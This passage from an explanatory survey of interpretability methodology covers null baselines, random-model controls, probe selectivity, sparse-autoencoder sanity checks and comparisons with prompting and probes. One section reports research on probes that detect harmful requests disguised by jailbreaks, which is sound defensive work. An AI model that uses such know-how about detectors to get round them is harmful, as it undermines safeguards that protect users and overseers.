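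Ranking heads one at a time can therefore miss heads that compensate for each other. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) already cautioned that the effect of removing several heads is not the sum of their separate effects. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removing the four heads together lowered accuracy by 69 percentage points, compared with a total of 37 when each was removed separately.

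Huang's study is a single-author preprint that tests two small, old models. It shows that the implementation error and the accuracy problem can occur, but not how often they affect published work. Huang also used only zero as the reference value, and an average or a value from another prompt might give a different ranking. The choice doesn't always matter. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on a set of mathematics word problems by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with averages. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6 points. Only running the comparison on GPT-2 small would show whether zeros and averages give similar results there too.

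## Baselines made of random models, features and labels

Huang compared the chosen heads with random heads from the same trained model. A null baseline goes further and removes the claimed structure altogether, so only the excess over it counts as evidence for the claim:

excess = score on the real model − average score on the null

Suppose, with invented figures, that a probe identifies the topic of a sentence with 80 per cent accuracy in a trained model and 72 per cent in a copy with random weights. If guessing would get 25 per cent, training accounts for only 8 of the trained model's 55 points above chance. The other 47 come from something the two models share, such as the words in the sentence.

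Researchers can build a null in many ways, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that they report which null they used, because each tests something different.

| Null | What stays the same | What a high score on it would point to |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the input text | Information in the text that survives any network of this shape |
| Some layers reinitialised | The other trained layers, often including the embeddings | Work done by the layers that remain |
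| Activations rotated at random | All distances and angles between activations | Overall geometry, with no special role for single neurons |
| Labels shuffled | The inputs and activations | A flexible probe, or a leak between training and test data |
| SAE features random | The activations and the size of the dictionary | A search through so many features that some fit by luck |

A null baseline has to suit the claim it tests. For example, rotating the activations doesn't test a claim based on a linear probe, because a probe trained on the rotated activations can learn the rotated direction and score just as well. Rotation is a useful test of claims about single neurons, since it mixes every neuron with all the others.

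Most of these nulls take little compute. Rotating a layer, reinitialising a block or shuffling labels requires at most one pass through the model and no retraining. Twenty random copies are enough to reach a p-value of 1/21, just below 0.05.

### Saliency maps that ignored the model

The practice became well known through work on image classifiers. A saliency map is supposed to mark the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's decision. A map that outlines the dog in a photograph looks right, but an edge detector would draw much the same outline without using the classifier.

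Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the model. They started with the simple model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its sensitivity to the two inputs is (w₁, w₂), so an explanation based on sensitivity must change when the weights change. They then randomised the weights of real networks all at once, cumulatively from layer to layer, or one layer at a time with the rest intact, and compared the maps from before and after. In a second test, they compared maps from a normally trained model with maps from a model trained on shuffled labels.

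*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed such tests because their maps did not depend on the model's weights or its training data. Such a map can't help anyone debug a classifier, because a broken classifier would produce the same map.

Researchers now use the test as a routine check, and sometimes conclude too much from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises an image classifier's weights layer by layer, finds that the maps change a lot, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. This shows that the maps depend on the model, but they could still mark the wrong regions.

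Failing the randomisation test can also be misleading. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. A useful method should highlight a different object for each model. Guided Backpropagation and the ordinary gradient method both passed this version of the test. Perhaps when an image contains only one object, a method has little else to highlight, whatever the model's weights are. The paper concludes that the result of the randomisation test depends on the task as well as the method, and points out that nobody knows what the correct map would be.

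### Control tasks and selectivity

A large probe can itself learn a task from its training labels, using the activations only to identify each word. Randomising the model does not address this problem.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this goes on. They studied ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to read each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on, with 45 possible tags). For the control task they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary. "Dog" might become a preposition, and it would then be a preposition in every sentence. Grammar is no help in predicting these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

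selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe has a selectivity of 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points, while a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has a selectivity of 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5. The larger probe is 0.1 points more accurate, but it learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is poor evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe was slightly more accurate on the control task than on the real one, for a selectivity of −0.7.

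Selectivity can guide probe design. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity on part-of-speech tagging from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to limit a probe's complexity at the time, did not reliably increase selectivity.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Probes predicted part of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than from its second (96.6 per cent), but selectivity was higher for the second layer (31.4) than for the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps with both part-of-speech tagging and the control task.

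Barez and colleagues present selectivity as current practice, but describe the control more loosely than Hewitt and Liang do, as random labels on the inputs. Hewitt and Liang give each word a fixed random label, so a probe that memorises the labels can use them on new text. If every occurrence of a word gets its own random label instead, memorising the training set can't help on new sentences, and the control score falls to chance. Subtracting that score from the score on the real task then shows only that the probe beats guessing.

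Chance can still be the right comparison. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, shuffles the targets ten times and averages the results. For numerical predictions it replaces the difference with a ratio:

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

A score of 1 means that the probe makes no errors, and 0 means that it does no better than on shuffled targets. For Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech figures, the ratio would be 0.90 for the linear probe and 0.63 for the larger one. The linear probe still scores higher, but the gap looks less dramatic than before.

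*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the logic of the control task. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, reached 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. Each random tag depends on the identity of the word, which the activations contain, even though the task was meant to use tags that the activations hold no information about. Low selectivity may therefore come from a powerful probe or from activations in which words are easy to identify, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

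A better control targets the confound that the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so position still predicts the labels as well as before, but nothing else does. All 50 of the paper's main probes had positive selectivity against this second control, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

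### Film reviews in a random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adapts the salmon demonstration to BERT, a widely studied language model, by replacing its weights with random ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the model, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked for signs of the review's sentiment. Some of the main directions of variation in the activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, as in the original salmon demonstration, and they expect the correlations to disappear after correction. A simple probe also scored above chance.

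A random network still gives every word its own embedding, so a sentence containing "dreadful" produces different activations from one containing "superb". A probe trained on labelled examples can learn to tell these activations apart.

In the harder cases, a result is far above chance and would survive any correction, yet is no better than a random network's. The paper's appendix tests for this by comparing a trained model with 100 randomised copies, using the p-value from the previous section.

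| Property | What was random in the copies | Result for the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (BERT, 1,000 sentences) | All weights | Every layer far above guessing, none significantly above the random copies |
| Part of speech (BERT, 500 sentences) | All weights | Only the middle layers significantly above the random copies |
| Latitude and longitude of places (Pythia-160M) | Everything except the embeddings | Final layers about 25 standard deviations above the random copies |

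In the geography test, a probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in coordinates, roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Passing those embeddings through random layers reduced the figure to about 38 per cent. The trained layers improved on it slightly. The share of variation explained is a better guide to how much the trained layers contribute than the effect of 25 standard deviations. That effect is measured against how much the random copies differ from one another, and they may differ so little that a small improvement could produce a large effect.

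The probe predicts sentiment well above chance from every layer of BERT, so the layers do contain information about it. The result does not show that training put the information there, but trained BERT's advantage over the random copies grows in the later layers, and a larger sample might make it significant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the same warning about part of speech. Much of that information is available from the tokens and survives a pass through random layers, so a layer can contain it without having computed it.

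Probes can give misleading results on random networks, and so can some causal methods, which find explanations in these networks. The later section on checking a full account of a mechanism covers the problem with causal methods.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

SAE features seem harder to get by accident, because a person or a language model can recognise a concept in one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training SAEs on open Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on several randomised versions of them. For one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random noise that had the same mean and variance. For another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. They also used Pythia's published weights from before training.

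To score the features, a language model first labels each one. Then a model sees texts with some tokens highlighted and predicts, from the label alone, whether the feature is active on those tokens. On the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped across the layers. Most standard SAE quality measures were also similar.

In a further control, Heap and colleagues took the trained model and replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared. Scores fell almost to chance, so the scoring method can give a low score when there is nothing to find. High scores seem to require that each token have a consistent embedding, which a random network also provides.

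Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if later features represent more abstract things. In the random models, features at every depth tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. A feature that fires only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe and gets a high score, but it is little evidence of what the model has learned.

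This supports a reply that Heap and colleagues raise themselves. Unlike a dead salmon, a random network preserves structure from its input. Most words and topics are rare in any stretch of text, and random layers may preserve or even sharpen that sparse pattern. On this reading, an SAE that finds the pattern is describing something real, and the mistake is to attribute its features to training.

The finding has limits. Random networks scored noticeably worse than trained ones on the smallest Pythia models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference. Another study found that SAEs extract much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suspect that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, do not correspond to sparse patterns in the input the way concepts in language do.

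### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Randomising the model doesn't show whether an SAE finds the right features in a trained one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first used artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at once.

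The usual measure of success is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error / average squared distance of activations from their mean)

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation. Korznikov and colleagues also used cosine similarity to measure how close each true direction was to the nearest learned one. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

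In the more realistic version of the data, some features were much more common than others. All four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them common. An SAE can reduce its error much more by learning common features than by learning one that hardly ever appears.

The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. It keeps a fixed number of features active for every activation, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think that this stricter rule allows fewer alternative solutions. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

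The TopK results strengthen the criticism by showing that the true features could be found in the simpler data, so the other designs didn't fail there because the task was impossible. Two SAEs also had the same explained variance even though one had recovered about five times as many features as the other, so explained variance alone couldn't show which was better. However, the artificial features were random directions that occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in text.

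### Partly random SAEs on real activations

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so for real activations Korznikov and colleagues built null baselines instead. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the feature directions and adds them up. The researchers trained SAEs with one of these restricted:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to use them.
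- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each feature responds to. The threshold for activity and the directions are still learned.

The paper's summary reports that the baselines matched the fully trained SAE. The baselines scored 0.87 against the SAE's 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. If the standard measures tracked whether an SAE had learned meaningful features, the fully trained SAE should have scored much higher. The interpretability score is a language model's accuracy at predicting, from a feature's description, which texts activate it. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the single feature most related to a concept, where guessing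 gets 0.5. The editing test swaps feature values between, say, Paris and Tokyo, and checks that the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

Those figures come from whichever baseline did best on each measure. The baselines' separate results are more mixed. They are for the BatchTopK design on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, averaged over three training runs.

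| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the fully trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder does well at probing and badly at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Only about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's features had interpretability scores above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE's features averaged 0.90.

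Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across three layers in two models. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. "Match" is therefore too strong, but training helps by much less than the raw scores suggest, even though it usually helps. In the table's probing results, the fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above guessing, while the SAE with a frozen decoder scores 0.19 above guessing with directions it never learned.

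On one layer of Llama-3-8B, a working SAE scored barely higher than a broken one on the editing test. A frozen SAE failed completely there, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.5 on probing, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing can get about half the maximum score. The similar editing scores of the other baselines on that layer therefore mean very little.

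### How much can a frozen SAE learn?

One objection is that these baselines are not true nulls. A partly frozen SAE trains on the same activations as the real one, and half of it can still adapt, so it may do well because it has learned something worth knowing.

The reply is strongest against the soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature direction has a chance of less than 1 in 10³¹⁵ of lying within the permitted range of any of their 73,728 random starting directions. That rules out an exact match, but a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still have a similarity of 0.6 with almost any feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1 and random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to the feature. A similarity of 0.6 would not count as recovery in a strict test, but it is much higher than a random direction would have.

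The researchers also tried tighter limits. At a minimum similarity of 0.95, which by the same arithmetic still allows a similarity of about 0.31 with a feature, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. This supports their view that the decoder can reach such scores while learning little about directions. But the fully frozen decoder scored only 0.55 for editing. The most natural reading is that editing needs only a little movement in the decoder's directions, and probing hardly any.

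Korznikov and colleagues found a similar pattern in normal training. After 5 per cent of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, but most of its directions were still near their random starting points. They suggest that the encoder mainly learns to pick useful combinations from a huge set of random directions, though they do not claim to have confirmed this.

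They also reject the conclusion that SAEs are useless. Good and bad SAEs both score high on a weak measure, so it can't show that a particular SAE is bad. They advise anyone proposing a new design to train all three baselines alongside it, repeat the runs where possible, and report the gap for each measure separately. Clearly beating the baselines would be better evidence for a design than a high score alone. The next section covers whether SAEs are more useful than prompts or ordinary probes.

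### Rejecting every null is not enough

A measure can also pass its null tests and still leave a claim unsupported. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, an October 2026 preprint, includes examples of both this failure and the more familiar one.

A rule for accepting maps between models failed in a familiar way, accepting 12 of 20 null maps. The researchers fitted a linear map from one Pythia model's activations to another's, and accepted it if it predicted new activations well or if the two sets of activations had a high CKA, a standard similarity score. Randomly rotating the map ruined its predictions but left CKA unchanged, because CKA compares the activations without using the map. In a separate intervention test, the researchers changed an activation in one model, used the map to carry the change to the other, and checked whether both models' outputs shifted in the same way.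 This test rejected all the null maps and accepted all four genuine ones.

For SAEs, the researchers began with a common way of labelling a feature, which is to find the token that it predicts unusually well:

enrichment = how often the token comes next when the feature is active / how often it comes next overall

A label passed if its enrichment was above 4. The test included four nulls for each of four layers across two Pythia models: a random direction, a real feature with its numbers scrambled, a real feature with noise added, and a feature that is almost never active. None of these 16 nulls passed.

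They then took the 150 most enriched features from each layer and tested whether the model uses them as labelled. They subtracted each feature's contribution from the residual stream and measured how much the loss rose. If the label is right, the loss should rise more where the labelled token comes next than elsewhere. They counted a feature as supported if this difference was more than 1.96 standard errors and the loss on the labelled token rose. They used matched controls from the same layer that were active about as often and as strongly but had a different label.

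Ablation supported 45% of the 405 features that could be tested against controls, and 0.5% of the matched controls. Enrichment is therefore informative, because a feature chosen at random from the same layer would almost never pass. Yet more than half of the labels failed, even though the earlier null test had a perfect record.

The null test was easy, because none of the 16 nulls had an enrichment above 1.2, while the real features behind the noisy copies scored between 137 and 187. The preprint acknowledges that this set of nulls "tests little". Nulls that fail by such a margin provide almost no evidence about how the test handles features with an enrichment of 10 or 50, where a wrong label is more likely to pass.

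The ablation test may also have caused some of the failures. To check, the researchers removed directions they had calculated from the model's own sensitivity, which should therefore affect the labelled token. In the smaller model, the test detected 90 per cent of these directions but supported only 40 per cent of the enriched features, so the test's poor sensitivity can't explain most of the shortfall there. In the larger model, removing such a direction often hurt other tokens more than the labelled one, so the ablation results for that model have no working check.

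A different intervention, adding a feature where it was inactive, supported more of the labels. It helped the model predict the labelled token for 65% of the features, although this experiment had no matched controls. Neither intervention supported the labels of 30% of the features. A feature may therefore be able to promote a token without the model depending on it to do so, and a label such as "predicts this token" doesn't specify whether the model depends on the feature.

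The researchers fixed their main comparison in advance but revised the analysis after seeing a first result of 0.46 against 0.07. They changed how they defined a feature's label, removed the feature and matched the controls. The rate for enriched features barely changed, so the main finding does not depend on these revisions. It does depend on leaving out 191 features whose labelled token was too rare in the test data, since counting them all as failures would lower the rate from 0.45 to 0.31. More than half of the 191 had the same label, the "send" in "Townsend", a name that appeared 140 times in one article used for labelling and never in the test data.

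## Baselines made of simpler methods

A method can beat every null baseline and still do its job worse than a simpler method. For example, an SAE could easily outscore the partly frozen versions that Korznikov and colleagues built and still work less well than adding a sentence to the prompt, so it needs a simple-method baseline too.

The right baseline depends on the task. Someone who wants a model to talk about baseball can ask for that in the prompt or fine-tune the model (train it further on suitable examples). Someone who wants to detect harmful requests can train a linear probe. A researcher who wants to know why a model did something odd can read the reasoning the model wrote beforehand.

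A feature may be real even if a simpler method outperforms it. For example, a feature could represent baseball and still be a poor way to make a model discuss baseball. But if sparse autoencoders split activations into the concepts that a model uses, they should make at least some tasks easier, and researchers have worked hard to find those tasks.

### The terms of a fair contest

Every method should get the same labelled examples, including methods that can work without them. Training an SAE takes no labels, but someone still has to pick the feature for a concept, and labelled examples can greatly improve that choice. Each method should also get the same amount of tuning, whether that means adjusting the steering strength, a probe's penalty on large weights, or the wording of a prompt. If a researcher tries twenty strengths for a new steering method but only one wording for the prompt, the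 difference in results will partly reflect the difference in tuning.

Cost is harder to equalise. One SAE can serve every concept that someone later looks for in it, while a supervised method has to learn each concept separately. If F is the one-off cost, n the number of concepts and c the further cost of each, then

cost per concept = F/n + c

An SAE has a large F and a small c, while a supervised method has almost no F and can also have a tiny c. In the benchmark described next, each machine-written example cost less than $0.00006, so the 144 training examples for a concept cost less than a cent. At that price, an SAE would have to replace the examples for more than 115 concepts to recover each dollar of its training cost. The calculation changes if an expert has to label the examples, or if nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for.

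The comparison also needs a held-out test set and preferably a shifted one, whose inputs differ from the training data in some known way. A shifted set is especially relevant here because some researchers expected a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts to perform better on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary probe.

### AxBench with and without its baselines

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model towards it, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

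Each concept had 144 training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the half that contained the concept, and the other half were ordinary responses from the model under study. The detection test added harder negatives that used a related word in another sense, such as a passage about a savings bank when the concept was river banks.

For steering, the model answered ten ordinary instructions per concept. A language model judged how well each response included the concept, how well it related to the instruction and how fluent it was, giving 0, 1 or 2 for each. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

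score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A response with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and any mark of zero makes the whole score zero. Steering strength affects this score because pushing harder along a direction made responses less relevant to the instruction for every steering method. Wu and colleagues therefore tried 14 strengths for each method and concept, chose the one that scored best on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five.

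The table gives a selection of the results, averaged over the four layers.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuning that learns a small edit to activations | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA, fine-tuning that learns small additions to the weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means, the average activation with the concept minus the average without | 0.239 | 0.942 |
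| SAE, feature chosen by its published label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts, with no access to the model | – | 0.914 |

The steering results look weaker when prompting is included as a baseline. The SAE scores less than a fifth as high as prompting. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, comes close to prompting on one layer of the smaller model, but on the larger model it scores 0.63 and 0.40 against about 1.07 for prompting. Without the prompting and fine-tuning rows, both methods would look promising, because ReFT-r1 more than doubled the next best score and the SAE feature, which needed no labelled examples, scored about two-thirds higher than a trained probe. Those comparisons are correct, but they leave out the simpler method that scored higher.

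The word-count row serves the same purpose for detection. A classifier that only counts words gets an AUROC of 0.914, nearly matching the chosen SAE feature's 0.917, so the feature's score alone is not good evidence that it has captured the concept. Wu and colleagues note that word counts exploit statistical quirks in machine-written text. A method can therefore do well on much of this test without access to activations.

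The methods also rank very differently on detection and steering. The linear probe is nearly the best method for detection but one of the worst for steering. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature raised its detection score by 0.222 but slightly lowered its steering score. These results show the difference between decodability and intervention effect on the ladder of claims.

Simple methods that read activations did slightly better than prompting at detection, although the prompted judge could only score passages 0, 1 or 2, which limits how finely it can rank them. In the steering comparison, prompting had an advantage because both models had been trained to follow instructions. The comparison is fair for deciding what a user should do today. It is less informative about steering as a safeguard against users who try to talk a model out of its instructions, which ordinary requests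 don't test.

### Did the SAEs only have bad labels?

Wu and colleagues accept that the published labels explain at least part of the SAEs' poor performance. An automated pipeline generated those labels, and it tends to describe features in terms of single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested the effect of better labels.

They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted a tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They matched features to tags using a version of the F1 score, which is high only if the feature is active on most posts with the tag and few without it. They dropped rare tags and features with little apparent effect on the model's output, and kept the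 best 50 matches.

Steering with these features on Gemma-2-9B did much better than AxBench had reported. On several forums it reached the score Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA, though prompting still scored higher. Jørgensen and Hansen excluded one of their two layers and four of the forums from all tuning, which makes it less likely that they fitted the pipeline to its test.

The comparison with LoRA is weak, however, because the LoRA figure comes from the original AxBench concepts, and nobody ran fine-tuning on the new ones. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, perhaps because "baseball" is an easier request than a typical SAE label, and fine-tuning might have improved too. The SAEs also had more tuning, with 20 strengths and 20 instructions for every feature.

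The pipeline also selected the concepts for the comparison, keeping only the best matches. The results can therefore show whether SAE features steer well towards some concepts, but a user with a particular concept in mind needs to know whether the SAE can steer towards that one.

The comparison with prompting is more informative because both methods used the same labels and instructions. When Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at how well responses included the concept, most of the gap between SAEs and prompting disappeared. That supports their claim that the new labels describe what the features do. The remaining gap in the overall score fits their description of steering as controlled damage to the model. They suggest that researchers can use this damage to check a label, even if it would be undesirable in a product.

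The features that the pipeline selected steered better than random ones even under their original labels, so the gain came partly from choosing better features and partly from labeling them better.

### A quiver with one more arrow

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison for detection, with 113 yes-or-no tasks. The tasks included identifying front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and text written by ChatGPT. The probes mostly used the activation at the last token of a prompt in Gemma-2-9B. The team repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

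Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression on the original activations and four other standard classifiers. Each method was tuned over ten settings.

To keep test scores from influencing the choice of method, Kantamneni and colleagues imitated someone who has to choose before seeing the test. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score. They did this once with only the ordinary methods available and once with SAE probes added, like another arrow in a quiver:

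value of SAE probes = test score of the best-looking method with them available − test score of the best-looking method without them

The value of adding a method can be negative, because the method may look best on validation data by luck. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes looked best on 14 of the 113 tasks, and having them available slightly lowered the average test score.

The researchers had expected SAEs to be more useful in difficult conditions, where starting from meaningful features might help more. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, reduced one class to as little as 5 per cent of the data, and mislabeled up to half the examples. With mislabeled data, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression because they couldn't use corrupted validation data to choose between methods. SAEs had no meaningful average advantage in any of these conditions.

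On eight shifted test sets, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the French translation, and it wasn't active at all on the French phrase. The feature was easy to interpret, but its natural label, "living rooms", was broader than what it responded to.

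One apparent success for SAEs depended on how much text each method could see. Probes on the last token alone beat the baselines 2.2 per cent of the time. When the SAE probe instead took each feature's highest activity anywhere in the prompt, its win rate rose to 19.6 per cent, but its opponents were still reading only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues then gave the baseline a way to use the whole prompt:

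score = sum over tokens of aₜ (xₜ · v)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, v is a learned direction that detects the property, and aₜ is a learned weight that decides how much the token counts. When this baseline was included, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 per cent.

*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a recurring pattern in which SAEs showed a promising improvement that disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline, even though they had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines.

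The pattern held when they used SAEs to inspect data. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as acceptable or not. Many sentences where the feature's classification differed from the official label did look ungrammatical, and the majority vote of three language models differed from a quarter of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Logistic regression also found this kind of mistake. The single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences that were mislabelled according to the vote. But all the classifiers had similar accuracy on the cleaned labels overall, so the feature must have been less accurate than logistic regression on the correctly labelled sentences.

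### Harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar comparison, in which a probe had to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, disguised some of the harmful requests. The data also included harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as asking how many words a harmful instruction contained.

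The shifted test set had 3,850 examples from different datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises that were missing from the 4,046 training examples. An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B was nearly perfect on it. No single SAE feature fit even the training data well. A probe on about 20 features did, and it also did well on an ordinary held-out test, but it did noticeably worse on the shifted set, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

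Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap, so a lack of chats in its original training did not fully explain it. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation also did worse than one trained on the activation itself, so the SAE had evidently lost some relevant information before anyone chose a feature.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because they were used to improve the training data, which presumably helped the linear probe too. While inspecting the SAE features that best separated the two classes, Smith and colleagues noticed one for question marks and found that only the harmless training data contained questions. They then corrected this and other formatting differences.

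Because of this and similar findings elsewhere, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. It concluded that a real breakthrough should have produced convincing successes more easily, but not that SAEs were useless.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputes what such experiments show about SAEs. He argues that even a perfect SAE, with nothing missing and every feature understandable, might not make probes with few features generalise better. He thinks the experiments test whether classifiers do better when they rely on a small set of sensible concepts, and they may not, however good the SAE is. He would find it fairer to have a person choose which features the classifier may use, based on what the features mean.

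A member of the DeepMind team replied that a result slightly below the linear probe would have been acceptable, but the large gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concept, or that "harmful intent" was not a single concept in the model. Smith and colleagues also say they are now less sure whether an ideal SAE should outperform the probe. The experiment is therefore good evidence for choosing a harmful-request detector, but much weaker evidence about whether SAE features are real. The linear probe was also nearly perfect, so an SAE could not have done much better.

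Marks also argues that when a successful baseline is itself an interpretability method, it weakens the case for SAEs but not for interpretability as a whole. If the baseline has nothing to do with interpretability, its success means the task needed interpretability less than people thought. He puts most linear probes in this second group, because researchers who use a probe only as a classifier never try to understand the direction it found.

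### Descriptions of activations and comparisons of models

Some methods use ordinary language to describe what an activation contains. A researcher passes an activation from one language model to a second, which might produce the description "the speaker in the text is hiding something." That description can be correct without revealing anything about the first model, because a careful reader could have guessed it from the text.

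The natural baseline is a language model that reads the text and answers the same questions without activations. Suppose the describer is right 85 per cent of the time and the text reader 82 per cent. Then at most 3 percentage points of the describer's accuracy can be evidence for using activations. AxBench used word counts as the same kind of baseline for detection.

Even if the text is hidden from the describer, activations carry a lot of information about the words that produced them. The describer could work out roughly what the text was and then guess from it, as any reader could. Swapping in an activation from a different sentence shows that the describer is ignoring the activation if its answer stays the same, but a changed answer may only reflect the new words.

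A stronger test uses a question whose answer isn't in the text. For example, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model on the claim that a fictional chemist was born in Lima, and another on the claim that she was born in Oslo. Both copies would then read the same sentence about the chemist, with no mention of her birthplace, and the describer would have to say which birthplace each copy had learned. A baseline that reads only the text gets identical input in both cases and can only guess. If the describer reliably gives a different answer for each copy, the difference must come from the activations.

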